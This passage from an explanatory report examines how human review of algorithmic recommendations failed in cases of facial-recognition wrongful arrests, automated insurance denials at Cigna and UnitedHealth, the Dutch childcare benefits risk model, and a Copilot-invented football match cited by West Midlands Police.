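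Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's box to appear, and searched less actively on days without it. The Polish paper cites an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less during colonoscopy. A change in attention would harm patients just as much, but a reminder or a few sessions without the software might reverse it, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

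A hospital that always keeps the software on may still have a problem, because its doctors also have to notice growths that the software misses. When the British breast-screening readers described earlier used AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did without it. The Polish study measured what happens when the AI is off, but the same habit of waiting for the software could explain both results.

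A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to introduce the software later, keep workloads similar, and follow the doctors for a year or more. It should include trainees, who have no earlier skill to fall back on. A simpler option for clinics that already use the software would be to switch it off for a randomly chosen session each week. Those sessions would give doctors the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended and let the clinic check whether their unaided detection rate was falling.

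## Cases in which a recommendation became the decision

When a recommendation harms one person, the evidence usually comes from a court file, an official inquiry or a journalist's account of internal documents. Readers can use these sources to trace a single output from the software to the arrest or refusal and see where the human check failed.

These cases can't show how often human checks fail, because nearly all the known cases are failures. When a detective looks into an alibi and discards a false match, there is no lawsuit or headline. The evidence also varies in strength. An inquiry makes findings, but a settlement usually doesn't, and a judge who declines to dismiss a lawsuit early on normally assumes, for that ruling, that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

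### A match that was only a lead

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. State police compared a still from the security video with a large collection of photographs, and their face recognition software returned an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams. According to Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, published in *The New York Times* in 2020, the document sent to the detectives stated in capital letters that the match was an investigative lead and not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest.

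The detectives therefore had to find independent evidence against Williams. Instead, they put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security consultant for the shop. She had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 on his front lawn, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence because a person made the choice. Suppose that matches are right half the time and that witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If police suspected someone for reasons other than appearance, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 94%. But an innocent person whom software selects from millions of photographs will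 resemble the culprit. If witnesses pick this lookalike 60% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt only to 57%. The pick in Williams's case should have raised it even less, because the consultant was judging from the same video as the software.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules, listed in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. Police may not arrest anyone because of a facial recognition match alone, or because of a match followed directly by a line-up. They also may not hold a line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. This last rule matters most, because it stops police from asking a witness to identify someone whose only link to the crime is a resemblance to the culprit. The city must also audit earlier cases in which a match helped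 obtain an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit's police told Michigan Public for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that they had already introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs after the Williams arrest. Extra sign-offs, like the EU's two-person check of biometric matches, add little if everyone compares the same photographs. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the ACLU, which represented Williams, refers to several more recent false arrests in the city.

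### Police practice outside Detroit

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police had arrested people after a facial recognition match without other evidence. According to Fortune (2025), 15 departments in 12 states had done this. In most cases, officers failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and they ignored evidence that contradicted the match. The investigation identified eight wrongful arrests. In six of these, police relied on problematic witness statements (Slashdot, 2025), so human agreement with the software was common and gave little protection.

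Nobody can calculate an error rate from these numbers. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) quotes the Post's warning that the eight arrests are probably a small sample, because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software. Biometric Update reports that the Post had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the software. Some wrong matches may end in convictions. In ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, one of Williams's lawyers says that people charged after a match and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty. But nobody counts the false matches that detectives discard or the correct ones that solve crimes.

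By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes a 50-year-old Tennessee woman whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police used the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

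*Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. According to his complaint, the detective relied only on a face recognition match, although the department's policy treats matches as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

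The case also involves a second human check, the arrest warrant. A judge who issues a warrant relies on what the detective writes, and a reviewer who doesn't know that a conclusion came from software can't ask what else supports it. The federal judge saw "good reason" to believe that a judge would have refused the warrant for Osorio if the detective had fully explained how he made the identification.

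### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many American states, a health insurer's own doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna handled these reviews with a system called PxDx. The software was a simple list that matched procedures to diagnoses, and it flagged any test that Cigna did not accept for the patient's condition. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

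The savings depended on doctors not reading the files. Having a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and expected that this would let it reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. The savings came to about $135 per claim, less than a doctor's review would have cost.

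Appeals corrected few of these denials. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

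Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect payment but not care. In the 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, the judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't provide oversight. But he assumed the allegations were true, and no court has yet established what the doctors did. He also found that PxDx had never reviewed a claim from three of the six plaintiffs.

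### UnitedHealth and the length of a stay

UnitedHealth's software nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on data from earlier patients. UnitedHealth promises in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the software allege that the company used it in place of those staff and physicians.

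InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes reporting by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the software projected. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not have allowed even one extra day on a projected 20-day stay without missing it, because 1% of 20 days is less than five hours.

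UnitedHealth disputes that its nH Predict software makes coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the nurses and therapists who coordinate care can approve coverage, but only physicians can deny it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. The company says coordinators use the software's estimate to plan for the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing the stay. Even on this account, the software affects when someone reviews a patient's coverage, although a physician must still find that the patient no longer qualifies before denying it.

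The widely repeated allegation of a 90% error rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Potter explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs say were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 180 reversals, and 99,800 denials would never be tested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but the untested denials could also include errors.

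A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software. UnitedHealth started using the software and naviHealth's reviewers at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it.

In March 2026, the *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed the nH Predict software, how it rewarded staff and what its internal AI review board did. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask that the case cover all affected patients, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

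### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could review the parents' paperwork, but they couldn't tell whether the score had a sound basis. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory.

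A high score did not by itself take away anyone's benefits, and much of the damage came from how the authority applied the law. If parents lacked proof of payment for a small part of their childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 might owe all of it because it could not prove it had paid a few hundred euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The authority also refused normal payment plans to many parents whom it accused of serious fault.

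Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell deeply into debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The model was only part of the cause, since investigators also targeted groups of parents without using it. A better model would have selected different families for checks, but they would still have faced ruinous demands over small mistakes.

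### An invented football match

In the most recent case, West Midlands Police in England used a language model, and no formal rule for checking its output has come to light. In autumn 2025, the force had to advise a local safety group about a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. It recommended giving no tickets to Maccabi's fans, citing an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

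The head of the police inspectorate set out the interim results of its investigation in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Commsrisk quotes the finding that the false claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable had repeatedly denied to parliament that the force had used AI, then admitted it in January 2026.

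Anyone could have found the error by checking a list of past matches. Nobody did, probably because the claim supported what the force already believed. The inspectorate concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation (Jacques, 2026, *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). It also criticised how the force handled other intelligence, so the ban might well have gone ahead without the invented match. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the chief constable has since retired, his successor has paused the use of Copilot, and the police watchdog is investigating.

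### The conditions behind the failures

These cases are most clearly alike in that people relied on the output without effective support from independent evidence. Such evidence often existed. Police could have checked where Osorio was, Cigna's doctors could have opened the files, and the West Midlands force could have looked up the match. The Dutch officials had the parents' paperwork but did not know why the model had flagged those parents.

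Lack of time explains only some of the cases. A doctor can't review a claim in 1.2 seconds, but the Detroit police arrested Williams 15 months after the theft, and a list of football matches takes a minute to check. More time helps only if reviewers use it to look at something other than the output.

Penalties for disagreeing with a recommendation are best documented in insurance. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, so a doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. UnitedHealth's alleged 1% target would have penalized disagreement more directly. There is no comparable evidence that the police officers in these cases feared punishment for rejecting a match.

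Finally, organisations often don't keep or publish records of overrides. ProPublica could not find out how many of the claims PxDx processed were approved. A manager who counts only completed cases won't notice if doctors never reject a flag.

Failures alone can't prove that these conditions caused the harm, because the same conditions may exist in offices where nothing went wrong. The call workers in Allegheny County were also under pressure to agree because they needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a "mandatory" label, but they still rejected 43% of the labels that appeared by mistake. Reviewers with independent evidence may therefore resist some pressure, although these workers may also have been more experienced or better managed.

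### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was clearly inattentive, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that rarely needed help.

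The cases in this section fit Elish's concern less well. Detroit paid Williams, Cigna and UnitedHealth are defending the insurance lawsuits, and in the West Midlands and the Netherlands the people who left office were at the top. The Kentucky detective is being sued personally, but a detective who can check an alibi has considerable control. However, these cases attracted courts, journalists and parliaments. The public rarely hears about it when an organisation quietly disciplines a junior employee for approving a bad output, so the problem Elish describes may be more common than these cases suggest.

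A frequent reply is that managers are at fault and the recommendation design is sound. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* similarly argues that police, not software, arrest people. The reply is right about much of what went wrong. Software did not set Cigna's scorecards, and police in Florence allegedly broke a sensible existing rule.

It is less convincing as a defence of the design, because a few bad managers are unlikely to be the cause when 15 departments in 12 states take the same shortcut. A rule that a match is "only a lead" is easy to ignore if the next step in the process accepts the match anyway. Detroit's settlement changed that step by forbidding a line-up until police have other evidence. An insurer could do the same by refusing to issue a denial until the doctor has opened the file and recorded which fact in it justifies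 the decision. A manager could still weaken such a rule, but only by changing the procedure, which an auditor could see.
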